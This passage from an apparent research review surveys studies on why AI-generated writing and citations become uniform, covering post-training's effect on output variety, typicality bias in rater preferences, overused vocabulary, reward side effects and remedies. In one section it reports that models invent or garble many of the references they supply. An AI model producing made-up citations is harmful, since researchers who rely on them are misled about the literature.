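Earlier evidence conflicts with this. *Who Gets Cited?* (2025) describes experiments by Algaba and colleagues (2025) in which models also preferred highly cited papers but favored more recent ones. The difference may be because those models generated reference lists rather than filling a gap in a particular argument. The preference for highly cited papers appears in both kinds of test, so it is the more dependable finding.

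A smaller share of the models' citations also disputed earlier work or presented it as a rival approach. Another model, which sorted the citations by purpose, classified 19% of the human citations as contrasting in this way, compared with 11% to 17% for the six models. When a model replaced a contrasting human citation, the replacement was also contrasting in only 35% to 51% of cases, and it endorsed the work it cited in 13% to 31%. Models replaced endorsements with contrasting citations in only 4% to 8% of cases.

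The test itself may account for some of the lost criticism, because a paper's author knows which earlier findings it disputes, while a model that sees two neighboring sentences often has to guess. A researcher who asks for "three papers that contradict this result" would presumably get more critical references. The test is more relevant to someone who lets a model fill in the citations without checking them. That would also be risky because the researchers could match only 40% to 82% of the models' references to a publication, compared with 87% of the human ones, a gap they attribute to invented or garbled references.

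Human authors cited themselves or a direct collaborator in 7% to 10% of cases, while the models cited the author or a collaborator in fewer than 2%. Some self-citation is justified because researchers build on their own work, but a model could also direct an author to relevant papers by strangers.

### What researchers who use AI cite

Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) found, in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, that papers written with AI cite newer and less famous work, the opposite of what one would expect if researchers simply accepted such suggestions. They examined 2.1 million preprints from January 2018 to June 2024 and identified each author's first paper with an abstract that showed signs of AI writing. They then compared how these authors' references changed afterwards with the references of similar authors who showed no such signs.

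Authors who had adopted AI became 11.9% more likely to cite books. The works they cited were about four and a half months newer on average and had been cited slightly less often. These changes are small, but they don't support the fear that AI users all cite the same classics.

Kusumegi and colleagues found similar changes in what people read. After Microsoft added a chatbot to its Bing search engine in February 2023, people who reached the preprint site arXiv through Bing opened books 26.3% more often, relative to people who came through Google. They also opened slightly newer papers with fewer citations. This is somewhat better evidence that AI search played a part, although the chatbot may also have attracted people with different interests to Bing.

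These findings are compatible with those of Liu and colleagues. In Liu's study, models chose every reference, mostly from memory, but the researchers in the preprint study may have used AI only to improve their English and picked the references themselves. Kusumegi and colleagues could detect AI use in an abstract but not in a literature search. They acknowledge they cannot establish cause, since people who adopt AI may differ from those who don't.

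The result describes the average reference, so it doesn't show whether researchers as a group now cite a wider range of work. If a thousand researchers each replaced a famous old paper with the same recent book, their references would become newer and less cited but also more alike.

*Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) seems to contradict the preprint study more directly. Physics World reported that the analysis, which Nature published in 2026, covers 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in six sciences. The researchers turned papers into embeddings and found that batches of papers that used AI covered a smaller area than batches that didn't.

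But "AI" here covers decades of machine learning, most of it for analyzing data. A chemist who trained a neural network to predict the properties of molecules in 2016 counts as an AI user, even if no model wrote any of the paper. The University of Chicago's *The Thrill of Surprise* attributes the pattern to these methods' need for a lot of data, which draws researchers toward problems for which plenty already exists. That explanation does not involve how chatbots write or which references they suggest. Hao and colleagues report that the first data from the era of language models fit the same pattern, but they call this evidence preliminary.

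The two studies also measure different things. Hao and colleagues looked at what papers are about, and Kusumegi and colleagues looked at what papers cite. Scientists could crowd into the same few research problems while each cites a slightly more varied set of earlier work.

### Whether uniform style leads to narrower sourcing

None of these studies tests whether uniform style causes narrower sourcing. Huang and colleagues come closest, finding that AI summaries took more from pages with words such as "because" and "definitely" and less from highly subjective pages. A system that writes in a confident, explanatory style might draw more readily on sources that already sound like that, and cautious or personal accounts would then be more likely to drop out.

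This correlation may have other explanations. Pages that say "because" may contain more facts that answer the question. Longer pages are also more likely to include such words, and the scoring method favored long pages because it scored each page by its best-matching passage. Averaging over all passages instead largely removed the apparent advantage of long pages.

Much of the other evidence suggests separate causes. The range of sources depends on a system's search engine, its owner, which publishers block it and the language of the question. Wright and colleagues made the same models' claims much more varied just by giving the models web pages to read. Yet when Liu and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 live web search, its citations remained about as uncritical as before. Better retrieval can apparently widen the range of facts a model uses without changing how critically it treats them.

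Researchers could test whether style affects which facts a model includes by giving it a fixed set of pages and asking it to answer the same question in several styles. If the confident answers left out facts that the cautious or conversational ones included, style would be affecting content. Changing the pages while keeping the style fixed would show how much the choice of facts depends on retrieval.

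## Training experiments on whether post-training is the cause

Post-training could make writing more uniform by reducing the variety of one model's answers, changing the average style of those answers, or making models from different companies more alike.

Suppose two base models each compare time to a river in half their answers and to a thief in the other half. Two answers then match half the time, whether they come from the same model or different ones. If post-training makes both models always choose the river, all their answers match. If it makes one model always choose the river and the other always choose the thief, each model's answers all match each other but never match the other model's.

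The makers of the leading chatbots rarely release their base models, so researchers mostly compare small, openly downloadable models before and after post-training.

### Variety within one model

Post-trained models are bad at choosing at random. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports a test in which models should pick every option equally often. The models gave the same option in more than 94% of calls, which the researchers trace to post-training. The test needs no human baseline because the correct answer is an even split. But people seldom ask chatbots to make random choices, so the result is weak evidence about stories or essays.

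Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, covered a much wider range of writing. They tested 13 versions of the smaller OLMo 3, which its makers had trained from one base model along three routes:

- Think went through supervised fine-tuning on about 2.3 million worked answers by two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. Direct preference optimization and reinforcement learning followed.
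- Instruct started from the fine-tuned version of Think. Its makers fine-tuned it again on about 2.2 million examples from more sources, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1, then applied the same two later stages.
- RL-Zero skipped fine-tuning and preference tuning and went straight to reinforcement learning. Its six versions cover four kinds of reward, including rewards for correct mathematics and for working code.

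Each version answered every prompt 16 times, across 15 tasks that included summarizing news, solving mathematics problems, writing stories and discussing contested values. Karouzos and colleagues measured variety as 1 minus the cosine similarity between two answers, averaged over pairs. The table gives the changes as a percentage of the base model's variety.

| Route | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference tuning | Reinforcement learning | Variety kept |
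|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | skipped | skipped | −7% | 93% |

In OLMo 3, the average distance between two answers fell from 0.32 to 0.12 for Think and 0.11 for Instruct. The effective number of different answers among the sixteen fell from about 3.4 to 1.8, though this was calculated somewhat differently from the number of metaphors earlier. Since all the versions share one base model and answered the same prompts, this is strong evidence that post-training reduced variety.

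It is harder to say which stage is responsible. Fine-tuning came first, and it left Think with so little variety that preference tuning could hardly remove more. Instruct's fine-tuning began from a model that had already lost 62% of its variety, and it restored about two-fifths of that, leaving the 38% loss. More fine-tuning can therefore increase variety, as *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) also found.

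Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the training examples matter more than the method, and that two teacher models are too few. That is plausible, but the two routes also use different types of examples and start from different points. A cleaner test would be to fine-tune the same base model on equal numbers of answers from two teachers and from ten.

RL-Zero's 93% doesn't show that reinforcement learning is harmless either. RL-Zero wasn't rewarded for good storytelling, and its stories beat the base model's only about half the time. A model whose storytelling has hardly changed will keep its variety. Where the reward was relevant to the task, reinforcement learning could narrow answers sharply. On school mathematics problems, it reduced Instruct's variety by an amount equal to 37% of the base model's.

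Earlier researchers had attributed the loss of variety to different stages of training. According to Karouzos and colleagues' summary, Kirk and colleagues (2024) found that reinforcement learning from human feedback reduced variety both among answers to the same request and across answers to different requests. Others found the largest loss during preference tuning for stories, or during fine-tuning for reasoning problems. These findings could all be correct if the loss depends on the training examples and on how much variety a model has left when a stage begins.

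### What kind of variety disappears

The wording of OLMo 3's answers stayed as varied or became more varied, even as their meaning narrowed. For Think's stories, a score for the variety of words and phrases rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while the average distance in meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Base models sometimes get stuck repeating a sentence, which may explain part of the low starting score for wording. Still, these results are a reason not to treat varied vocabulary as a sign of varied ideas.

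*More Aligned, Less Diverse?* (2026) reports the opposite for vocabulary. In English news writing, newer post-trained models used a narrower range of words and grammar than older models without post-training. However, anything else that changed between the two generations could be responsible. The OLMo comparison is better evidence about the effect of post-training, although it covers only one family of models.

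The answers also improved. GPT-4.1-mini, acting as judge, picked the stories by Think and Instruct over the base model's more than 97% of the time. The base model solved 56% of school mathematics problems in a single attempt, and Think solved 93%.

Some of the lost variety consisted of mistakes, since there are many ways to get a problem wrong, so Karouzos and colleagues also measured variety among correct answers alone. Less than 10% of the loss remained on one programming test, compared with 57% to 64% on mathematics problems and 83% on instructions with checkable requirements. Losses in opinion essays can't be separated this way because the essays have no answer key.

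Some of the largest losses were on contested questions. On prompts from PRISM, a collection of conversations that often concern values, Think lost 78% of the base model's variety. Variety was measured with embeddings, which are poor at detecting disagreement, so this figure doesn't show how much variety of opinion was lost. A program that checks whether one text contradicts another detected more contradiction than agreement among Think's answers, but not among Instruct's. Karouzos and colleagues could not tell whether Think's contradictions reflected several positions or just inconsistency.

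### How a taste for familiar text removes variety

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verbalized Sampling* that raters prefer text that sounds familiar, an explanation that would apply even if the training method worked perfectly. Psychologists have found that people tend to like things they have met before and to find easily read statements more believable. Zhang and colleagues call the resulting preference typicality bias.

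They describe the reward for an answer y to a prompt x as a sum of its real quality and its typicality. Leaving out a noise term that is the same for every answer to a prompt, the formula is

r(x, y) = quality(x, y) + α log p(y | x)

Here p(y | x) is the probability that the base model gives answer y. The number α is positive if raters like typical text and zero if they don't care.

Preference tuning then looks for new probabilities, q, that earn a high average reward without departing too far from the base model. A number β sets the penalty for departing from it. The best solution is

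q(y | x) ∝ p(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β)

where ∝ means that one rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Putting the first formula into the second produces the term exp(α log p / β), which is just p raised to the power α/β. Combining this with the p already there gives

q(y | x) ∝ p(y | x)^(1 + α/β) × exp(quality(x, y) / β)

If several answers are equally good, the last factor is the same for all of them and cancels. When α is positive, the tuned model therefore raises the base model's probabilities for these answers to a power above 1.

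Suppose three metaphors for time are equally good, and a base model compares time to a river with probability 0.5, to a thief with probability 0.3 and to a weaver with probability 0.2. If α is twice β, the power is 3. Cubing the probabilities gives 0.125, 0.027 and 0.008, which add up to 0.16. Dividing each by 0.16 gives new probabilities of about 0.78, 0.17 and 0.05. The river metaphor's share of answers rises from half to more than three-quarters.

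Zhang and colleagues tested whether raters prefer typical answers using HelpSteer, a collection in which people rated answers for correctness and overall helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with the same correctness score, raters tended to find the more typical answer more helpful. The estimate of α was 0.57 using a Llama base model to measure typicality and 0.65 using a GLM base model, each with a margin of 0.07.

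This supports the direction of the effect but not its size. The estimates use the average log-probability per word fragment, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer, so one can't insert 0.57 into the formula to calculate the power. Raters may also have good reasons to find typical answers more helpful, since a clear, grammatical explanation is more predictable than a garbled one, even if both are correct. Raters who prefer the clear explanation are not biased, but their choices would still reduce variety.

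The same arithmetic shows when less variety within each model makes different models more alike. If two companies' base models both give river, thief and weaver probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the chance that they choose the same metaphor is 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2², or 38%. Cubing and rescaling the probabilities raises it to 64%. But if the second model gives river 0.3 and thief 0.5, the same step lowers the chance of a match from 34% to 27%.

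So typicality bias makes models more alike if their base models produce the same responses most often, and less alike if they don't. This could explain why Qiu and colleagues found that newer models repeat themselves more but resemble one another less.

But typicality bias can't explain all of the house style. Words like "underscore" are rare in ordinary text, and raising a small probability to a power above 1 makes it smaller, unless something else favors the word.

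### Words and grammar before and after post-training

*Do LLMs write like humans?* (2024) compares human texts with texts that several versions of Llama 3 and GPT-4o wrote from the same prompts. Post-trained models differed from people in grammar and rhetoric more than base models did, and the differences persisted in larger models.

*Attribution Quality in AI-Generated Content* (2025) summarizes a test in which each model had to continue 500 words of human text. Post-trained models used present participial clauses, such as "highlighting the need for reform" at the end of a sentence, two to five times as often as people. They used nouns built from other words, such as "implementation", 1.5 to 2 times as often. GPT-4o also used "camaraderie" and "palpable" more than 100 times as often as people.

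*Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) reached a similar conclusion using different texts. The Llama 3.1 base model matched human style best overall, and davinci-002, an OpenAI base model, did very well on one aspect of style that most other models got wrong. Some texts from a post-trained version of GPT-3.5 had nearly identical style scores, a sign that the model's writing had become more uniform as well as different on average.

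Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, looked for the words responsible. They gave a small Llama base model and its post-trained version the first halves of 9,853 biomedical abstracts from 2020 and had both continue them. The uses per million words included:

| Word | Base model | Post-trained version |
|---|---|---|
| nuanced | 0.6 | 51.4 |
| underscore | 4.3 | 124.9 |
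| firstly | 2.4 | 119.2 |
| radar | 0.6 | 16.4 |

The base model produced about 2.3 million words, so a word with a rate of 0.6 per million came up only once or twice. This makes the exact increases for such words unreliable. "Radar" seems to be an accident of the sample, because a few of the abstracts were about radar.

The post-trained version used 814 words significantly more often than the base model did, and it used 813 of these more often than the original authors had. Of 32 words that earlier researchers had identified as typical of AI, 28 were on the list. This is good evidence that much of the overused vocabulary, at least in Llama's scientific English, comes from post-training.

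Comparing the two versions doesn't show which part of post-training is responsible. Juzek and Ward think human feedback is the most plausible source, but the versions also differ in fine-tuning, safety training and training to use software tools.

Post-training can remove a habit as well as add one. *The Last Fingerprint* (2026) describes a small test with Llama 3.1 in which the base model wrote ten essays and used four em dashes in about 8,200 words. The post-trained version used none in about 9,200 words. Its essays also had fewer headings, lists and similar formatting features (5 compared with 28). The base model therefore already used em dashes, and other companies' post-training may have strengthened a habit that Meta's suppressed. Four em dashes are too few to prove much, particularly if they came from one or two essays.

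### Whether raters like the overused words

Juzek and Ward then tested human feedback more directly. They had the post-trained Llama write hundreds of versions of each of 50 scientific abstracts and selected 30 pairs of about equal length. In each pair, one abstract contained many of the words that post-training had made more common, and the other contained few. Juzek and Ward left out "delve" and other notorious words because raters might have recognized them as signs of AI.

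The 400 participants came from countries such as Nigeria, Kenya and the Philippines, because AI companies often hire raters in the Global South. After excluding people who failed attention checks or answered too fast, Juzek and Ward had 4,039 judgments. Participants preferred the abstract with more of the words 52.4% of the time.

Such a small preference could produce a strong habit, because preference tuning can make a model consistently produce what only a slight majority of people chose. But the evidence that the preference exists is weaker than the researchers suggest. Their main test treats all 4,039 judgments as independent, although each person made up to 20 of them. A second analysis accounts for this, but its reported significance comes from comparing 52.4% with zero instead of 50%. Its results imply a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points and a 95% confidence interval of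 49.3% to 55.5%, which includes the 50% expected if people had no preference.

Preferences may also differ from word to word. Participants chose the abstract with more of the overused words 54.5% of the time when it did not contain "nuanced", but only 46.6% of the time when it did. Yet "nuanced" had the largest increase of any of these words. If raters dislike the word, their preferences can't explain why Llama uses it so much. However, raters in 2025 may have been tired of a word that seemed fresh to the earlier raters whose choices helped train the model.

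### The goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a more specific case. After the company launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, ChatGPT's use of "goblin" rose by 175% and its use of "gremlin" by 52%. The words appeared in metaphors unrelated to folklore, and later models used them even more.

OpenAI found that mentions of goblins were concentrated in "Nerdy", an optional personality with instructions to be playful and wise. Nerdy answers made up 2.5% of all ChatGPT answers but contained 66.7% of goblin mentions. On average, a Nerdy answer had about 78 times as many goblin mentions as other answers.

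The instructions did not mention goblins, so the company examined the rewards it had used in training. It compared answers to the same task with and without "goblin" or "gremlin". In 76.2% of the datasets it checked, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality favored the answers that contained either word.

During training, mentions of the creatures also rose in answers without the Nerdy instructions, by nearly the same proportion, even though the reward applied only to answers with them. OpenAI also found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the example answers it had used to fine-tune GPT-5.5. It describes a loop in which a reward makes a word more common, the model's answers become training examples, and the examples make the word more common again. Mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had increased in the same way.

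OpenAI's account is probably the clearest of how a house style can begin, because it connects particular words to a particular reward, but the company is describing its own product. It doesn't report training the same model with and without the reward, which would settle whether the reward caused the habit. Mentions of goblins fell in GPT-5.4 because OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality, so the drop doesn't show what happens when the reward is absent from the start. GPT-5.5 never had the personality but mentioned the creatures more than GPT-5.4 did, which fits the idea that the habit had got into its training examples.

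The goblins also made ChatGPT less like its competitors. An accident in one company's rewards can explain why its models have a recognizable style of their own, but other companies' models would share that style only if their makers used similar rewards or trained on ChatGPT's answers.

### Whether graders favor common arguments

Companies may have similar rewards if their graders give high scores to the same kinds of writing. Kim and colleagues tested six automatic graders on the debate essays. Two were reward models based on human preferences, Skywork-V2 and ArmoRM. Two were procedures for having a language model judge answers, MT-Bench and WildBench. The other two were a language model that scored the quality of arguments and a reward model for creative writing.

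The researchers first compared essays whose main argument was unique with essays whose main argument also appeared in others from the same debate, using 102 debates that had both kinds. They then paired human and model essays that made equivalent main arguments, and compared 550 pairs from 140 debates. The figures are the percentages of debates in which a grader preferred each type of essay.

| Grader | Shared over unique, human essays | Shared over unique, model essays | Model over human, same argument |
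|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2 | 74.7 | 72.3 | 100.0 |
| WildBench | 70.3 | 64.0 | 89.5 |
| ArmoRM | 67.0 | 66.3 | 100.0 |
| MT-Bench | 64.3 | 69.4 | 89.3 |
| Argument quality | 62.0 | 63.7 | 96.2 |
| Creative writing | 59.3* | 61.8 | 50.7* |

\* Not statistically significant.

The graders' near-unanimous preference for model essays is hard to interpret. Companies tune their models with graders of this kind, so the models may score well because they have already learned what such graders like. The graders also preferred human essays that made shared arguments. The contributors wrote those essays without any such training, so this preference is better evidence that these graders could push models toward common arguments.

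Common arguments may be common because they are good, and the grader that assessed argument quality specifically also preferred them. Kim and colleagues did not ask people to judge the same pairs, so their results can't show whether the graders overvalue common arguments compared with human readers. They also did not train a model with any of these graders to see whether its arguments became less varied.

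Jiang and colleagues collected 31,250 human judgments, an unusually large number. For each of 50 open-ended requests, 25 people rated each of 15 answers, and 25 people compared each of ten pairs of answers. Most such collections have only about three raters per item, too few to distinguish real disagreement from occasional mistakes. With 25, the researchers could see that people often split almost evenly over which of two answers was better.

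Jiang and colleagues compared average human ratings with scores from 56 language models, six reward models and four language models acting as judges. The scores correlated considerably less with the human ratings when the answers were of similar quality or when people disagreed. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the models fail to give similar scores to different answers that are equally good.

Part of this drop is a statistical effect. Suppose a grader's scores equal the true quality plus random errors. If s is the spread of true quality and e the spread of the errors, then

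correlation = s / √(s² + e²)

When s and e are both 1, the correlation is 0.71. If we keep only answers of similar quality, so that s is 0.5, the correlation falls to 0.45 even though the grader's errors are no larger. Answers that people disagree about also tend to have averages near the middle, so the same effect may lower the correlations for them.

But even ordinary errors in a reward model could reduce variety in training. If people like two answers equally and the reward model happens to score one slightly higher, preference tuning will favor that one every time, whereas human raters would make such mistakes in different directions.

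### Rival explanations for likeness between companies' models

None of these experiments measured whether post-training makes different companies' models more alike. That would require comparing several companies' base models with one another, then comparing their post-trained versions in the same way. Until someone does this, post-training remains a likely contributor to the similarity, alongside several other possible causes.

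Shared pretraining text may have given different companies' base models the same favorites. The test by Zhang and colleagues provides weak evidence for this, because base models from two companies gave similar estimates of how much raters like typical text. But that shows only that the two models roughly agree about what is typical, and the researchers did not compare the models' writing. If base models do share favorites, pretraining and post-training would both be causes, because pretraining would supply the favorites and post-training would make them more dominant.

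Models may also learn from one another's writing. OLMo 3 certainly did, because its makers disclose their training data. The Think version learned from answers by QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, and the Instruct version learned from answers by OpenAI's models. A GPT model also chose the better answer in some of the pairs used for Instruct's preference tuning. An American research model can thus pick up habits from Chinese and American companies' models without anyone intending it. Karouzos and colleagues did not measure whether OLMo came to resemble the models it learned from, but fine-tuning rewards that resemblance.

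This kind of copying happens during post-training, so a comparison of versions before and after would count it as an effect of post-training. But to fix it, companies would need examples from more writers, whereas fixing a problem with raters' taste would require different raters or a different way of using their judgments.

Model-written text on the web can also end up in pretraining data. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* suggests that davinci-002 did well partly because it was the last model in the comparison without such text in its training data. But the Llama 3.1 base model is newer and did better, so some exposure to AI text during pretraining evidently doesn't prevent a base model from writing much like a person.

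Chat templates, the hidden markers that show a model where the user's message ends and its own answer begins, may also make answers more uniform. In *The Price of Format*, Yun, An and colleagues (2025) gave five post-trained models the same requests with and without the markers, in nine tasks. Answers were more varied without them in 41 of the 45 comparisons. When asked for 1,024 random news headlines, one model covered sports, health, politics and other subjects in response to a plain request, but wrote mostly about science with the full template.

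Removing only part of the template increased variety less than removing all of it. Replacing the usual markers with meaningless symbols, or with the plain words "user" and "assistant", still reduced variety. This suggests that the layout of a conversation itself triggers the habits a model learned in post-training.

Some of the extra variety may be of little use, because a model's answers can drift off topic without its usual template, and irrelevant text counts as different when answers are compared by their embeddings. Answers with the template also scored higher on a reward model for a set of general requests. To separate the template's effect from that of the training, Yun and colleagues fine-tuned a small Llama model on the same examples with and without the template's markers. The version trained without them gave more varied answers in eight of nine tasks, and its answers to the general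 requests scored at least as high on the reward model. The markers themselves therefore seem to have some effect on variety.

However, these tests measured variety within each model and did not compare models with each other. Most companies use a similar conversational layout, which could make their models more alike, but it could also narrow each model's output in a different way. For example, if one model wrote mostly about science and another mostly about sports, each would be repetitive, but their writing would not be similar.

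The remaining possibility is that models resemble one another because they all repeat human clichés, such as "the river of time". The debate essays offer some evidence against this, at least for the reasons that models give. Kim and colleagues took human and model essays with the same main argument and grouped their reasons by content. Of the models' reasons, 46.6% were in a group of their own, and another 46.3% were in groups where at least 70% of the reasons came from models. Only about 7% were in groups where people contributed more than 30% of the reasons.

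If the models were just repeating what people usually say, many more of their repeated reasons should have appeared in the human essays. But those essays were written by invited experts, who may have left out the obvious points. Letters from ordinary readers might contain many more of the models' repeated reasons.

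## Attempts to restore variety

The training experiments leave open whether post-training destroys variety or only hides it, and testing remedies can help answer this. If a different prompt brings variety back, the model could still produce it, and post-training had changed only what the model writes by default. If only retraining helps, post-training changed more than the default. This reasoning isn't conclusive, because a remedy can add new variety instead of recovering the old.

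### Rewording the request

The easiest remedy is to change the prompt. Before collecting any data, Schaeffer and colleagues wrote five alternatives to their plain request for a metaphor. The first only added the word "creative". The second asked for an original metaphor that avoids clichés, and the third for one inspired by an unexpected domain. The fourth told the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery. The fifth told it to consider what most language models would write and then do something else. The same fifteen models answered each version on the same twelve topics as before.

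The researchers measured variety partly by effective rank. This applies the formula for the effective number of metaphors to directions in embedding space, so a score of 10 means that the answers vary as much as if they differed equally along ten directions. The poet prompt had the largest effect:

| Measure | Plain request | Poet prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Effective rank, all models together | 43.7 | 120.2 |
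| Effective rank, within one model | 17.4 | 28.9 |
| Average cosine, all models together | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| Effective number of ideas | 3.34 | 3.99* |
| Share of sorted answers with the most common idea | 48% | 34% |

\* Not a statistically significant change.

Effective rank nearly tripled, which means the answers differed from one another in many more ways. But they were not much further apart, since the average cosine fell only from 0.66 to 0.56.

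The number of ideas hardly changed, though the counting method could easily miss new ones because an idea counted only if at least ten of the 100 answers sorted for a topic shared it. With the plain request, 20% of answers fit none of the counted ideas, and this share was about twice as high with either the poet prompt or the prompt to avoid the usual metaphor. Some of the extra answers may contain rare new ideas, and others may just be hard to classify. The prompts clearly made the most common idea less frequent, but what replaced it is uncertain.

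Rewording did much less to separate the models from one another. The researchers averaged each model's answers and found that, with four of the five rewordings, the averages were slightly closer together than with the plain request. The averages did spread along a few more directions, but the better prompt would add little to the variety a user gets by switching from one company's model to another's.

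The poet prompt made answers about 26% shorter, so longer answers can't explain the gains. Schaeffer and colleagues did not test whether the metaphors were good. They point out that companies could add such instructions behind the scenes, so users wouldn't need to know to write them themselves.

### Asking for several answers with probabilities

Zhang and colleagues, who traced the loss of variety to raters' preference for typical text, proposed a prompt called verbalized sampling. The user asks the model for five responses, sampled at random from everything it might say, along with the probability of each. In a stricter version, each response must have a probability below 0.10.

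The idea is that a tuned model gives the most typical answer to any request. It would therefore give one particular joke when asked for a joke, but a plausible range when asked for a range of jokes with probabilities.

In one example, the prompt was to write a story that starts "Without a goodbye". Three direct requests all produced stories about a woman named Elara who has vanished, leaving her side of the bed cold. With verbalized sampling, the stories were about an email from a friend moving to Patagonia, the last star in the universe going out, and a DJ who collapses mid-song.

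Across poems, stories and jokes, the method raised variety to between 1.6 and 2.1 times the level of direct requests, as measured by embeddings. People noticed the difference too. On a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar), they rated pairs of outputs as follows:

| Task | One at a time | Plain list | List with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
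| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, nearly all the improvement came from asking for a list. The probabilities mattered more for poems and stories.

*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) gives another reason to doubt that the probabilities are essential. It tested simple questions with many correct answers and found that verbalized sampling did about as well as telling the model to list all the answers, or slightly worse. When GPT-4o could give up to 100 answers, its coverage was 92.8% with the plain instruction and 87.2% with probabilities added. For a small Llama model, the figures were 92.4% and 93.8%, respectively. Listing facts is quite different from writing poems, so both results may hold.

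The most informative test of what reduces variety used Tulu 3, a family of models whose makers released a version from each stage of training. Zhang and colleagues had each version write poems and scored variety as 1 minus the average cosine similarity between the poems. The base model scored 45.4%. With direct requests, the score fell to 20.8% after supervised fine-tuning and 10.8% after preference tuning. With verbalized sampling, it stayed at around 30% throughout post-training.

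So preference tuning seems to have hidden variety that the model could still produce. The loss during fine-tuning was harder to undo, since even with verbalized sampling the model's output was much less varied than its base version's. However, when a model writes five poems in one answer, the earlier poems are part of its input and it can avoid repeating them, so some of the 30% may come from this and not from recovered variety.

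The tests of random choice also suggest that the variety is present in the models but hidden when they give one answer at a time. *Sample What You Say* (2026) describes models that nearly always give the same option when asked for a random draw, yet can correctly state, in a single answer, how often each option should come up.

A varied list doesn't necessarily make the public's writing more varied, because everyone who asks may get the same list. *Inducing Sustained Creativity and Diversity in Large Language Models* similarly criticizes existing methods for giving everyone with similar questions a uniform type of "creativity".

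### The dispute over min-p

Another approach changes how the software picks each word, without changing the request. A model assigns a probability to every possible next word or word fragment, and a setting called temperature controls how often the software picks unlikely ones. Min-p sampling discards any option whose probability is below a chosen fraction of the most likely option's. If the fraction is 0.1 and the most likely option has a probability of 0.5, every option below 0.05 is discarded. This should allow a high temperature, and so more variety, without producing nonsense.

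Because most answers remained very similar under min-p, Jiang and colleagues concluded that the remedy had to come from training. But min-p itself may not work. Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025) reanalyzed the evidence for it in *Min-p, Max Exaggeration* and found that its inventors, Nguyen and colleagues, had left out a third of the scores from their human evaluation. In 12 comparisons with two standard methods, min-p was significantly better in five, but in only one after a correction for the number of tests.

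Nguyen and colleagues then ran a second evaluation, which they interpreted as confirming the benefit. According to the reanalysis, min-p led only under settings where it scored lower on quality and variety than it did under other settings. Schaeffer was the lead author of both this critique and the later one of Jiang's study, so the two are not independent. The omission of scores is documented, though, because the inventors added them after he pointed it out. The failure of one doubtful sampling method is weak evidence against using prompts to restore variety.

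### Fine-tuning on many people's answers

If narrow examples cause the loss, examples from many people should reverse it. Skobelev, Fithian and Han tested this in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*. Their measure is the collision ratio, which compares how often two answers from a model match with how often two people's answers match:

collision ratio = Σ q² / Σ p²

Here q is the share of the model's answers that go to each option, and p is the share of people's answers that do. Suppose 60% of people answer yes to a survey question and 40% answer no. Two random people agree with probability 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52. If the model answers yes 90% of the time, two of its answers agree with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. The ratio is 0.82 / 0.52, or about 1.6. A ratio above 1 means the model's answers are less varied than people's.

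The researchers had four small post-trained models from the Gemma and Qwen families answer questions from three large opinion surveys as members of particular demographic groups. Before further training, three had median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, and the fourth, a Qwen model, was already close to the human level.

After about 3,000 training examples of real people's answers, the median ratio was within 10% of 1 for every model on every survey. A little training could move the ratio further from 1, however, and the Qwen model that had started near 1 rose to 2.22 on one survey before it came back down.

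The researchers also compared the structure of programs that models and people had written for the same problems. The median ratios ranged from 0.74 to 1.64, where 1 means the model's programs were as varied as people's. Both Qwen models were more varied than people, and both Gemma models were less varied. Fine-tuning on people's programs moved all four models closer to 1, reducing variety in the Qwen models and increasing it in the Gemma models.

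Skobelev and colleagues also proved that this has to happen if the training succeeds:

|model's collision probability − people's collision probability| ≤ √KL

KL divergence measures how badly the model's probabilities fit people's, and it is zero when they are identical. If it is 0.01, the two collision probabilities (the chance that two answers match) can differ by at most 0.1. Fine-tuning therefore has no built-in tendency to make answers uniform, and with enough examples it reproduces their variety.

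This is some of the best evidence that the training examples matter, and it has the human baseline that most studies of model variety lack. But the collision ratio measures only the amount of variety, so it is exactly 1 even if 90% of people say yes and 90% of the model's answers are no. Survey questions also have a short list of options, and thousands of people have already answered them, whereas nobody has a comparable collection of human opinion essays on next month's budget.

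### Rewarding variety directly

Typicality bias comes from the raters' own taste, so more data would not remove it, but changing the training goal might. Karouzos and colleagues list several proposals for doing this, some of which control entropy, the quantity −Σ q ln q used to calculate the effective number.

In a simple version, the model earns a bonus of τ times its entropy. In the earlier formula for preference tuning, α was the strength of raters' taste for typical text and β the penalty for departing from the base model. With the bonus, the best solution becomes

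q(y | x) ∝ p(y | x)^((α + β) / (β + τ)) × exp(quality(x, y) / (β + τ))

With α twice β and no bonus, the power was 3, and the river metaphor's share rose from 50% to 78%. A bonus with τ equal to α brings the power back to 1, so the metaphor's share returns to 50%.

With the same numbers, the last factor now divides quality by 3β instead of β, so an advantage in quality that would have made one answer 20 times as likely as another makes it only 2.7 times as likely. A developer who increases variety in this way also gets more of the weaker answers, unless the reward for quality goes up too.

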